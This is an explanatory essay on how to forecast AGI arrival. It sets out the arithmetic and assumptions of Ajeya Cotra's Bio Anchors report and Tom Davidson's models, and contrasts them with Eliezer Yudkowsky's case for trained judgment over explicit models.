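# Explicit quantitative models versus trained judgment in forecasting when AGI will arrive

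## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do, so a single system could take over a tax lawyer's job one week and a structural engineer's the next. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but people who fund or carry out work on its dangers have to plan around a date. Two groups who take those dangers seriously have disagreed about how to think about that date. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, stated their assumptions, put a number on each and computed a probability for every year. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that such a calculation misleads when nobody knows its central quantity. He thinks forecasters do better to rely on a practised sense of which guesses tend to fail, and to admit that timing is very hard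 to predict.

The calculation is an *explicit model*. Another person can inspect it, change any of its numbers (its *parameters*) and run it again. Yudkowsky's alternative is *trained judgment*, or intuition, which produces an estimate from experience without a written calculation.

### The organisations and the people

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its staff did the forecasting work in question under the old name. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had supported AI safety since 2015. Its spending has since grown, reaching over $1 billion across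 all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

A grantmaker has a stronger case for funding work on AGI's dangers over malaria vaccines if AGI is ten years away than if it is a century away. Around the start of 2019, Open Philanthropy began to build a "Worldview Investigations" team to examine and document the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Joe Carlsmith, who joined the team and later led it, recalls a slogan for the hypotheses it was investigating, "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad," in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). His colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote the report on "AI soon."

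Cotra went on to lead the organisation's technical AI safety programme in 2024. She has since joined the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page, she assesses the risk that people lose control of such systems. Holden Karnofsky, who publicly defended her report, co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive, later co-chief executive. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile, he now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing the risks of its own systems.

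MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it first aimed to speed the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he came to see making such an AI share human values as a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to solving it. It took its present name in 2013. In its account of its history, MIRI says that its efforts have failed to prevent an emergency, and it calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the problem. Malo Bourgon is its chief executive and Nate Soares is its president. MIRI's *Team* page lists Yudkowsky as co-founder and board member.

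Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, giving it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Open Philanthropy's opinion about timing therefore mattered to MIRI financially as well as intellectually. Scott Alexander, who introduced the dispute to a wider readership in *Biological Anchors*, guessed that the foundation held most of the money in the field.

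Most of what people call MIRI's position on forecasting is Yudkowsky's own writing. MIRI published a series of dialogues with other researchers in 2021 and 2022, but the argument about timelines is his. His colleagues may well accept its conclusion without accepting every step.

### From the 2020 report to the present

Cotra worked on her report from about May 2019 to July 2020. She started three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 and finished a month after GPT-3. In September 2020 she posted the report on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI. The report is usually called Bio Anchors because she estimated the computation needed to train an advanced AI by comparison with biology, such as the human brain. She then worked out when a developer could afford that much computation. The report runs to more than 200 pages with its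 appendices and remains a draft, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes. It comes with a working model in the programming language Python.

The report put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15% and the median arrival date at about 2050, according to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). These figures were close to Cotra's own all-things-considered view at the time, and they recur throughout the later argument.

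In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread the key graphs on social media, since the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and there might be errors. She had put most of her effort into the structure of the argument and described the particular numbers as "very much in flux". People on both sides later treated 2050 as the organisation's date, although her announcement gives little support for doing so.

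Yudkowsky published his criticism in December 2021 as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". It is a fictional dialogue that opens in 1988. A character called Eliezer, who has Yudkowsky's 2021 rules of thumb but no knowledge of events after 1988, argues with Hans Moravec, a real roboticist who published a forecast of human-level AI for around 2010. A third character, Humbali, repeatedly interrupts to argue for humility and good calibration. Later, a character called "OpenPhil" defends the 2020 report. Because Yudkowsky wrote all the parts, OpenPhil's lines are good evidence of how he understood the organisation, but not of what anyone there said.

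Karnofsky answered within the month, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He mainly objected that Yudkowsky had attacked assumptions Cotra never made, especially that AGI will come from present machine learning methods. Karnofsky read her estimate as a soft upper limit on when advanced AI will arrive, because once developers can afford one known but very wasteful route to it, somebody has probably taken either that route or a cheaper one.

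Cotra has revised her own dates since then. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025, this time alleging that bad timelines had controlled where Open Philanthropy's money went.

### The terms

In this literature, a *timeline* is what someone believes about the year in which AGI will arrive. The most careful timelines are probability distributions over all the years in which it might arrive. Cotra's two figures are points on such a distribution. If the probability that AGI arrives is 15% by the end of 2036 and 50% by the end of 2050, then the probability that it arrives between those dates is 35%. The remaining 50% covers every later year and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

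The *median* is the year by which the probability of AGI having arrived reaches one half. Someone with a median of 2050 thinks AGI is about as likely to arrive before that year as after it, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2050. Cotra, who held that median, also saw about one chance in seven of arrival within sixteen years, which might matter more to a planner than the median.

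Cotra's figures concern *transformative AI* (TAI), which differs somewhat from AGI. TAI is AI that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output now grows by about 3% a year and so doubles in about 23 years; at 30% a year it would double in less than three. Many narrower systems might together cause this speedup without any one of them being general, a case Cotra discusses. Yudkowsky writes about AGI, and that difference alone makes comparisons between his dates and hers rough.

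A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, whereas the work of training an AI system is measured in total FLOP, and arguments in this area go wrong when people confuse the two. Moravec's figure for the human brain, 10 trillion operations per second, is a speed. A machine running at that speed would perform a little under 10<sup>18</sup> operations in a day. Cotra set out to estimate the total number of operations needed to train a system before anyone can use it.

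The last three terms describe where a forecast comes from. A doctoral student who wants to know when she will finish her thesis can count the chapters left, estimate the weeks each will need and add them up. This is an *inside view*, a forecast based on the particular causes at work in the case. She can instead look up how long earlier students in her department took. This is an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. The set of past cases is the *reference class*. She has to choose it, and she can't tell from the records which set is right for her. Based on all doctoral students in the department, she might expect to need two more years, but based on those who had already written four chapters, she might expect to need eight more months.

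The split between Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky doesn't match the split between the outside view and the inside view. Cotra's model is largely inside view, since it reasons from the causes she thinks will govern the arrival of TAI. Yudkowsky has Humbali argue for the outside view and Eliezer lecture him for it, but he relies on a reference class himself when he invokes "Platt's Law". This half-joking rule, named after Charles Platt, holds that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and a median of 2050 in a report from 2020 fits it exactly. Karnofsky objected that much of the critique comes down to "Look at the reference class you're in", and that the earlier forecasts in that class don't look bad.

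### Two questions in one exchange

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argue about whether Cotra chose sensible assumptions in her report and drew the correct dates from them. They also argue about whether building a quantitative model like hers is a good way to form a belief about when AGI will arrive.

Whether a forecast was accurate and whether its reasoning was sound are separate questions. A forecaster can reason badly and hit the right year, or reason well and miss it because of something nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in the dialogue, where Eliezer calls Moravec's justification for 2010 completely broken but adds that strong AI might arrive in 2010 anyway. Karnofsky sees a closer link between accuracy and method. He takes Yudkowsky to expect AGI between 2025 and 2040, and argues that if this is right, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was extremely good and should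 raise our opinion of the reasoning behind it. A method that gets close on a hard question does deserve some credit. But Moravec's is only one of many forecasts people made in those decades, and some of them were bound to land fairly near the truth.

Readers' forecasts can differ from a model's output, as they did among people who used Bio Anchors. Cotra's median was about 2050. Karnofsky's was about 2060, partly because he likes to adjust toward later dates when a claim carries a heavy burden of proof. He also knew several people who had studied the analysis and come away with medians fifteen years away or less. As he points out, this spread shows that Bio Anchors doesn't automatically lead everyone to a median thirty years away. But if careful readers can take the same calculation and reach dates decades apart, their forecasts still depend a good deal on judgment, and anyone who recommends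 the practice faces the awkward question of what the calculation added.

Karnofsky's reply doesn't take that up at length. He treats Bio Anchors as "a tool for informing AI timelines" rather than a source of final opinions, and he concedes that people who expect AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology will find no argument in it for changing their minds. He also says that the post does not address what some people had called the "meta-level core thing", though he might write about it later. He doesn't explain the phrase, which most likely refers to the part of Yudkowsky's dialogue about method. There, Eliezer says that "AGI eventually" is predictable but its timing almost never is, and that people learn only through long experience which what-ifs have any force.

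The reply is mostly about Cotra's numbers and how to read them, while much of the dialogue is about whether anyone should forecast that way. Karnofsky said beforehand that he was leaving method out of this post, so his silence on it is not a concession. How he, Cotra and their colleagues would answer has to be inferred from their other writing, most of it done for other purposes.

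## How an explicit model turns assumptions into a date

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecasts when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI) with the machine learning methods of 2020 and later improvements to them. It doesn't directly forecast when somebody will build TAI. Epoch AI says this approach treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Computation has the advantage that people can count and price it.

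The calculation compares two quantities. One is the computation that training requires, which falls as researchers find better algorithms. The other is the computation a developer can afford, which is the money it will spend on one training run multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. If Cotra had known the requirement, the date would simply be the year in which the affordable amount overtakes it. She didn't know it, so she wrote down six ideas of what it might be, gave each a wide spread of values, and weighted them by how plausible she found them:

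P(Y) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> × Pr[ C<sub>i</sub>(Y) ≤ S(Y) × D(Y) ]

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the weight on anchor i, C<sub>i</sub>(Y) is the computation required under that anchor with the algorithms of year Y, S(Y) is spending on the largest training run, and D(Y) is FLOP per dollar. For each anchor, the model calculates the probability that the computation this spending can buy in year Y is at least the computation required. The weighted sum of these probabilities is the probability that TAI is affordable by year Y.

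### The computation each anchor requires

An *anchor* is a biological quantity from which an estimate starts. The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) assumes that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over the 10<sup>9</sup> seconds from birth to age 32. She then multiplies by about a thousand, because present AI systems need far more experience than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly as much text as a hundred people could read in their lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, went through 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra says she chose the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily".

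Three more anchors start from the size of the brain and ask how much training a neural network of about that size would need. They share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P<sup>α</sup>

F is the computation the network performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to handle about as much as a person does in a second. Cotra sets it at about 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. P is the number of adjustable values in the network. Engineers also call these values parameters, but they are different from the parameters of a forecast.

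She bases her figure for P on existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per adjustable value for each input. She guesses that a transformative system would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, partly because people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4. Together these ranges allow 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> adjustable values, and she centres her estimate on 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. Such a network needs K·P<sup>α</sup> training examples. Researchers have found that larger networks need more examples in existing systems, and the formula follows this pattern with α at about 0.8.

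H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience the network needs before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. That signal comes almost immediately when a network is learning to predict the next word, but might take months when it is learning to manage a research project. If we use 10<sup>15</sup> as a round number of examples, a horizon of one second gives 10<sup>16</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. An hour gives about 4 × 10<sup>34</sup>, and four months gives 10<sup>38</sup>. These are close to Cotra's medians for her short, medium and long horizon anchors. The choice of H alone therefore changes the requirement by a factor of ten million, and Cotra calls it "currently my biggest source of uncertainty".

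She thinks short horizons might be enough for a lot of paid work. In her example, a system that handles customer service calls spends most of its training learning to produce sensible English, which it can practise a word at a time. But a transformative system may also need abilities such as learning new skills quickly. Natural selection shaped those abilities over generations that lasted years, so training for them might take correspondingly long episodes.

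The genome anchor assumes the same brain-sized network and long horizon but far fewer training examples. Cotra estimates the number of examples from the size of the human genome in bytes, on the idea that the genome holds the information that evolution had to accumulate.

For the evolution anchor, she adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second, and assumes 10<sup>21</sup> of them were alive at any time. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution, this comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She thinks engineers could probably use less computation than evolution, which involved needlessly large populations, but she leaves the figure unchanged, which she calls "an easy fudge", because she might also have undercounted.

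| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest fall allowed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon network | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon network | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
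| Long horizon network | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | higher still | 10% | – | – |

Some summaries differ from this list. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, for instance, lists five anchors and gives an evolutionary figure of 10<sup>45</sup>.

### The weights

Before weighting the anchors, Cotra lowered the probability they gave to small compute requirements. She reasoned that if a few million dollars' worth of computation were enough for TAI, some company would already have built it, or would at least be making a lot of money from something close to it. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This removed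 about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short horizon anchor's. It also partly explains why the lifetime median in the table is higher than the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that multiplication alone gives.

She set the weights starting with the anchor that requires the most computation. She gave a 90% probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Her main reason was that AlphaStar, which by her estimate used less computation than all animal nervous systems perform in one second, could do far more than the first animals with neurons. She then gave 80% to the long horizon anchor or less, which she treats as a cautious default.

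She then had to divide the 80%. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because of the argument about companies and partly because machines learn from experience much less efficiently than children. She gave the medium horizon anchor the most, 30%, because she thought researchers would find ways to train long-range skills without running through months of experience for every example. The long horizon and evolution anchors got what remained, 15% and 10%.

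Cotra calls the division "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person", and says she can see how someone might put a third rather than 80% on the long horizon anchor or one that needs less compute. For the remaining 10%, in which training would need even more compute than the evolution anchor, she assumes that nobody develops TAI this century, so with her weights the model can't give a probability above 90% for any year before 2100.

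### What a developer could afford

The other half of the model covers the price of compute and the budget for it. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025 and that the price of a FLOP would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run up to 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that spending would double every two to three years after that. A billion dollars at the 2025 price buys 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, less than the median requirement under every anchor.

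Spending on a training run can't double forever, so Cotra capped it at 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. In 2050, the cap would limit spending on one run to about $500 billion. Without it, spending would be near or above a trillion dollars. The price of a FLOP would have halved ten times since 2025, so a dollar would buy about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and $500 billion would buy about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>.

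Halving the medium horizon requirement every two years for thirty years would cut it by a factor of more than 30,000, but Cotra allows at most a thousandfold fall. If that limit works as a hard stop, the developer can afford the median requirement in 2050, which is 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, but not the long horizon requirement, which is still 10<sup>34</sup>. So in 2050 the developer can afford the median requirement under four of the six anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight. Each anchor covers a wide range of possible requirements, so an affordable median means only that somewhat more than half of that anchor's probability counts toward the total. The total can therefore be somewhat below one half.

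### A simplified sum

A much shorter calculation shows which assumptions have the most effect on the date. In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Suppose that TAI needs 10<sup>35</sup>, and that effective compute, meaning affordable computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows 3.6 times a year. Astral Codex Ten gives that as the yearly rate Cotra expected. The gap is a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>, so the number of years is

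12 / log<sub>10</sub>(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6

and TAI becomes affordable around 2042.

The date depends much less on how much computation TAI requires, which Bio Anchors uses biology to estimate, than on how fast effective compute grows. If TAI needs ten times as much computation, the date moves by only 1.8 years, and an error of a factor of ten thousand moves it by about seven years. If effective compute grows by a factor of 7.2 a year instead of 3.6, the wait falls from 21.6 years to 14.

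The full model gives a later date than this sum, mainly because growth slows. Effective compute can grow as fast as 3.6 times a year only while spending is climbing quickly from a low base. Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, cheaper hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.3 a year, spending by 1.3 or 1.4, and better algorithms by up to 1.4. Together they multiply it by about 2.5 a year. At that rate, closing the same gap takes 30 years. Once spending reaches its limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and effective compute less than doubles each year. If algorithms then reach their limit too, growth falls to about 1.36 times a year, and each further factor of ten takes seven and a half years. This slowdown is why the model puts so much probability on the second half of the century and later.

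### The output, and what it is a forecast of

Epoch AI gives the model's result as a 10% chance by 2031, a median of 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra also ran it with one set of inputs she considered conservative and another she considered aggressive. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability by 2036 was 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones. With the conservative inputs, the median was 2090. All three runs use the same formula, so the differences come entirely from her inputs.

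These are probabilities that a developer could afford the computation, so a reader still has to infer a date for TAI from them. In passages that Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra says she expects the model to overestimate the chance of TAI in the near term, because a developer with enough computation might still lack suitable data or face delays from testing and regulation. For dates as far off as 2075, she expects it to underestimate the chance, because somebody would probably have found another way to build TAI by then. Some of her technical advisers thought the probabilities were too low in general.

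She decided to treat them as a rough central estimate, and admits that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" when she did. That is trained judgment by the definition given earlier, and it comes after all the arithmetic. It didn't move the date far, since her own median was about 2050, but nothing in the model required her median to be so close to its date.

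### Measured inputs and judged inputs

Some inputs come from measurements. Researchers know roughly how much computation AlphaStar and GPT-3 took to train, how many operations existing networks perform per parameter, and how hardware prices have fallen. But Cotra had to extrapolate all of these far beyond the measured range. She had to assume that a pattern found in the networks of 2020 would hold for a network more than a thousand times larger, and that hardware prices would keep falling for decades. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she considered her price forecasts pretty unreliable after 2040.

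Other inputs are judgments from the start, including the horizon length, the factor of a thousand on the lifetime anchor, the weights, the 1% limit on spending, and the limits on how far algorithms can improve. The widths of the spreads are also partly judgments.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress mixes the two kinds of input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained well-known image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the newest system needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 system to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The same paper gave a halving time of 13 months for software that solves a standard set of optimisation problems. According to Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, a 2013 study of six other fields suggested 13 to 36 months, but she didn't examine that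 study in detail herself.

She then used halving times of two to three and a half years, slower than either of the first two figures. She argued that large groups of researchers had worked directly on those narrow tests, whereas nobody can work directly on the cost of training a system that doesn't exist yet. Progress toward TAI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These are fair reasons to expect slower progress, but they don't establish how much slower, and she wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" on that point.

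The simplified calculation, using Cotra's assumptions about growth in spending and hardware after 2025, gives a wait of about 25 years with the measured halving time of 16 months. The wait is 30 years with a halving time of two years, and 34 with three. Cotra's adjustment therefore added five to nine years, whereas a tenfold change in the requirement would shift the date by about two and a half years.

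Cotra also said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Most of her effort had gone into the compute requirement, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also notes. Later data contradicted her on algorithmic progress more than on anything else.

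An explicit model therefore contains plenty of intuition, but unlike an unaided guess, it puts that intuition in particular places, where somebody else can find it and put in a different number. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares some of Cotra's inputs to Bio Anchors with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events, answered overlapping questions. Their median forecasts were that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, with the computation needed for a given task halving every 1.6 years. But they expected hardware prices to fall more slowly, and the largest training run to cost $35 million rather than her $1 billion. With their numbers, the model gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with about 46% with hers.

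The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, but more expensive hardware and much less spending. These differences would have been hard to find if both sides had given only dates. The comparison doesn't show whose numbers are better, and it doesn't help evaluate a judgment that both sides share because it is built into the formula.

### Two models by Tom Davidson

Tom Davidson wrote two further models at Open Philanthropy, where he was a senior research fellow according to Lawfare's *Tom Davidson* page. They show how much a forecast depends on the choice of formula.

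The first leaves out nearly everything that Cotra put in. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone should expect who knows only that people have been trying to build AGI for some time and haven't managed it. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, he treats the effort as a series of trials, each of which either succeeds or fails. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is, and each failure is evidence that it is low. In the simplest version, after n failures the probability of success on the next trial is

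1 / (n + 1/f)

where f is the probability one would have given to the very first trial. Setting f at one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, the classical formula for this kind of problem. Davidson wanted something less naive, so he chose f by looking at how often comparable efforts had succeeded, such as attempts to develop other ambitious technologies. This makes the model an outside view, and f depends on the reference class.

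One model treats each calendar year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (n + m − 1 + 1/f), where f is the assumed chance of success in the first trial. If f is 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. It is about 9% if f is 1 in 100, and 1.5% if f is 1 in 1,000. Laplace's rule, which sets f at 1 in 2, gives 20%.

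Calendar years are a crude measure, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1957. Davidson also counts trials in researcher-years or in computation, which raises the probability because much of a fast-growing field's total effort falls in the next few years. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% defensible. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* called the use of a first-trial probability "utterly wrong", arguing that AGI research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise answer, but less so if the model is only a starting point for a more detailed look, as Davidson's title suggests he intended.

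His second model, the compute-centric model of 2023, goes in the opposite direction. Astral Codex Ten describes it as an updated Bio Anchors with an added term for AI that improves AI. In Cotra's model the requirement falls on a schedule she wrote down in advance, whatever AI systems can do by then. In Davidson's, AI gradually takes over the tasks that make up research, so progress speeds up as the systems improve. In its barest form the model needs two equations:

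E = C × A and A ∝ Q<sup>r</sup>

E is effective compute, C is physical computation, and A is the quality of algorithms. Q is the total research done on algorithms so far, including research by AI, and r is the number of times A doubles each time Q doubles. As E grows, AI does a larger share of the research, so Q grows faster and raises A, which raises E again.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, so research per year is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the gains from better AI. Nobody has measured r when AI does the research, so its value is also a judgment.

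Adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The outside view differs from these two inside-view models by more than they differ from each other. Bio Anchors gives about an 80% chance of TAI by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* puts the semi-informative priors at about 18% for the same year, though that figure is for AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and no more expensively. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether a model has the right form, as distinct from doubt about its parameters, and a modeller can't find it by trying different numbers in one formula. Cotra's spreadsheet had no input for research done by AI, so a user who expected such research to matter could only guess at a faster halving time and enter that.

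## What trained judgment is and how it differs from the inside view

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky responds to Cotra's calculation by relying on a learned sense of "which what-ifs have any force behind them" rather than a calculation of his own. He thinks people acquire this skill by watching their own and other people's guesses fail over many years, and he doubts that anyone can pick it up by reading his essays.

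### Learning which doubts matter

A what-if here is a possibility that would overturn a conclusion and that the listener can't immediately refute. Anyone can keep inventing them. Eliezer's example is the idea that UFOs are aliens who let people glimpse them because being glimpsed raises their status. He can refute any one such idea, but then somebody brings him a similar one. He would like to pass on his ability to sense that such an idea is wrong before he has worked out why.

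When people can't refute a what-if, he advises them to keep looking for a model that makes narrower predictions instead of acting on the what-if. He considers a model good if it concentrates its probability on few outcomes, as a physicist's model does when predicting what a dropped phone will do. If the search fails, they should spread their probability over the possibilities and remember that the spread describes their own ignorance. Somebody who knows more may reasonably have a narrower spread, so "too confident" is not much of a criticism by itself. The risk is concentrating probability on the wrong outcomes. If two people concentrate theirs on different outcomes, he says, they should look for an experiment whose result they would predict differently.

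In one example, Eliezer claims that someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a human one with less computation than the brain uses. One reason he gives is that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. This is a disadvantage because a fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible. He also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He thinks evolution is very unlikely to have done much better with the software for general intelligence, which evolved much more recently than neurons.

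Humbali, the character who pleads for humility, objects that general intelligence might require simulating the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, which would take far more computation than Moravec's estimate allows. Eliezer dismisses this. Moravec then suggests that the changes in protein production behind long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, might add a lot to the computation the brain performs. Eliezer takes this doubt seriously. He doesn't call it very probable, but he wouldn't be astonished to read it in a science headline. Humbali finds the two doubts equally plausible and asks how anyone can tell them apart, and Eliezer answers, "Experience with Reality yelling 'Gotcha!' at myself and historical others."

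Humbali's doubt requires the brain to be close to the most efficient design possible, with nothing an engineer could simplify, while Moravec's requires only that scientists have underrated a process they already know about, which happens fairly often. Moravec left that process out of his own estimate because it is slow and local compared with the spikes passing between neurons. Someone building an explicit model could, like Eliezer, ignore Humbali's doubt and widen a range to allow for Moravec's. Yudkowsky wouldn't deny this. He says he can put his sense into words for a particular case, but he doubts this helps much unless the listener can then handle the next case alone.

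The example works better as an explanation of the skill than as evidence that Yudkowsky has it, because most readers will agree with him about neurotransmitters without decades of practice. The example is also about how much computation a mind needs, and he thinks Moravec's figure for the brain is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

One of Yudkowsky's own mistakes is more informative. He had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop, in an exchange that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky concentrated on AI that improves itself. In the following years, systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 became capable quickly because developers gave them far more computation, before any AI was redesigning itself. In a 2021 conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, which MIRI also published, Yudkowsky said he had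 been too focused on answering Hanson, and on an audience that took Hanson seriously, to ask how reality might depart from his own beliefs in either direction. He concluded more generally that the direction in which people usually argue with you may not be the direction in which you are wrong.

He learned this lesson from a particular failure, and it changes what he checks the next time, so it is a fair example of what he means by training. It doesn't help him estimate how large his next error will be.

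### Why he names no year

Humbali eventually accuses Eliezer of having shorter timelines than OpenPhil. Eliezer replies that naming particular years harms one's thinking, and that he has avoided turning his intuitions into numbers for fear that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He also says timelines aren't great for one's mental health, and worries that other people may be more vulnerable to them than he is.

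Yet he admits that he has a forecast. Anybody who makes plans gives some futures more weight than others, so their actions imply probabilities even if they never state any, and actions that don't fit together undermine each other. He says his own behaviour seems to imply a distribution with a median well before 2050, though he doesn't claim that it is a good one. He thinks a wise forecaster will admit that any probabilities about timing are intuitive, and won't expect them to be accurate until the end is near, if then. He advises adopting a policy that can work with no more than two years' warning.

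With these concessions, Yudkowsky claims much less for trained judgment than he might seem to. He thinks people can use it to recognise a bad reason for choosing a date, but he doesn't think they can use it to find a good date. He gives planners who need a date little more than "well before 2050".

One of Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo shows why he is wary of putting forecasts into words. When Ngo asked how governments would behave after a century's worth of change in a decade, Yudkowsky answered that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anybody commercialised self-driving cars. In a comment added on 14 November 2021, he called this "incautiously put" and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". His original wording had claimed more than he believed, which is the danger he describes, but he could correct it because he had written it down.

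Yudkowsky also chooses to withhold some of his reasons. In a second conversation with Ngo, he says that he has specific ideas about how to reach AGI other than by making networks larger, and that these ideas lead him to reject estimates like Cotra's. He won't explain them because he thinks that if they are right, publishing them would do the world a disservice by helping people build AGI, and if they are wrong, an argument based on them is unsound.

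So part of what looks like intuition is an argument that he could write out but has chosen not to, and readers can't easily tell which part. If his opinion comes from experience, they might come to share it by getting similar experience, but practice won't teach them a technical idea that he is keeping to himself.

### The argument of 2008

Yudkowsky defended unspoken judgment long before Bio Anchors, in a July 2008 blog post called *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. His example is catching a ball. A fielder who worked out a probability for every spot where the ball might land, and revised them all at each glance, would drop it. The brain's own ways of handling uncertainty work better here than deliberate arithmetic. Yudkowsky writes that it is "more important to catch the ball than to be consistent", though he thinks the laws of probability still apply to the fielder, because anyone whose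 choices fit no consistent set of probabilities will accept some combination of bets that is certain to lose money.

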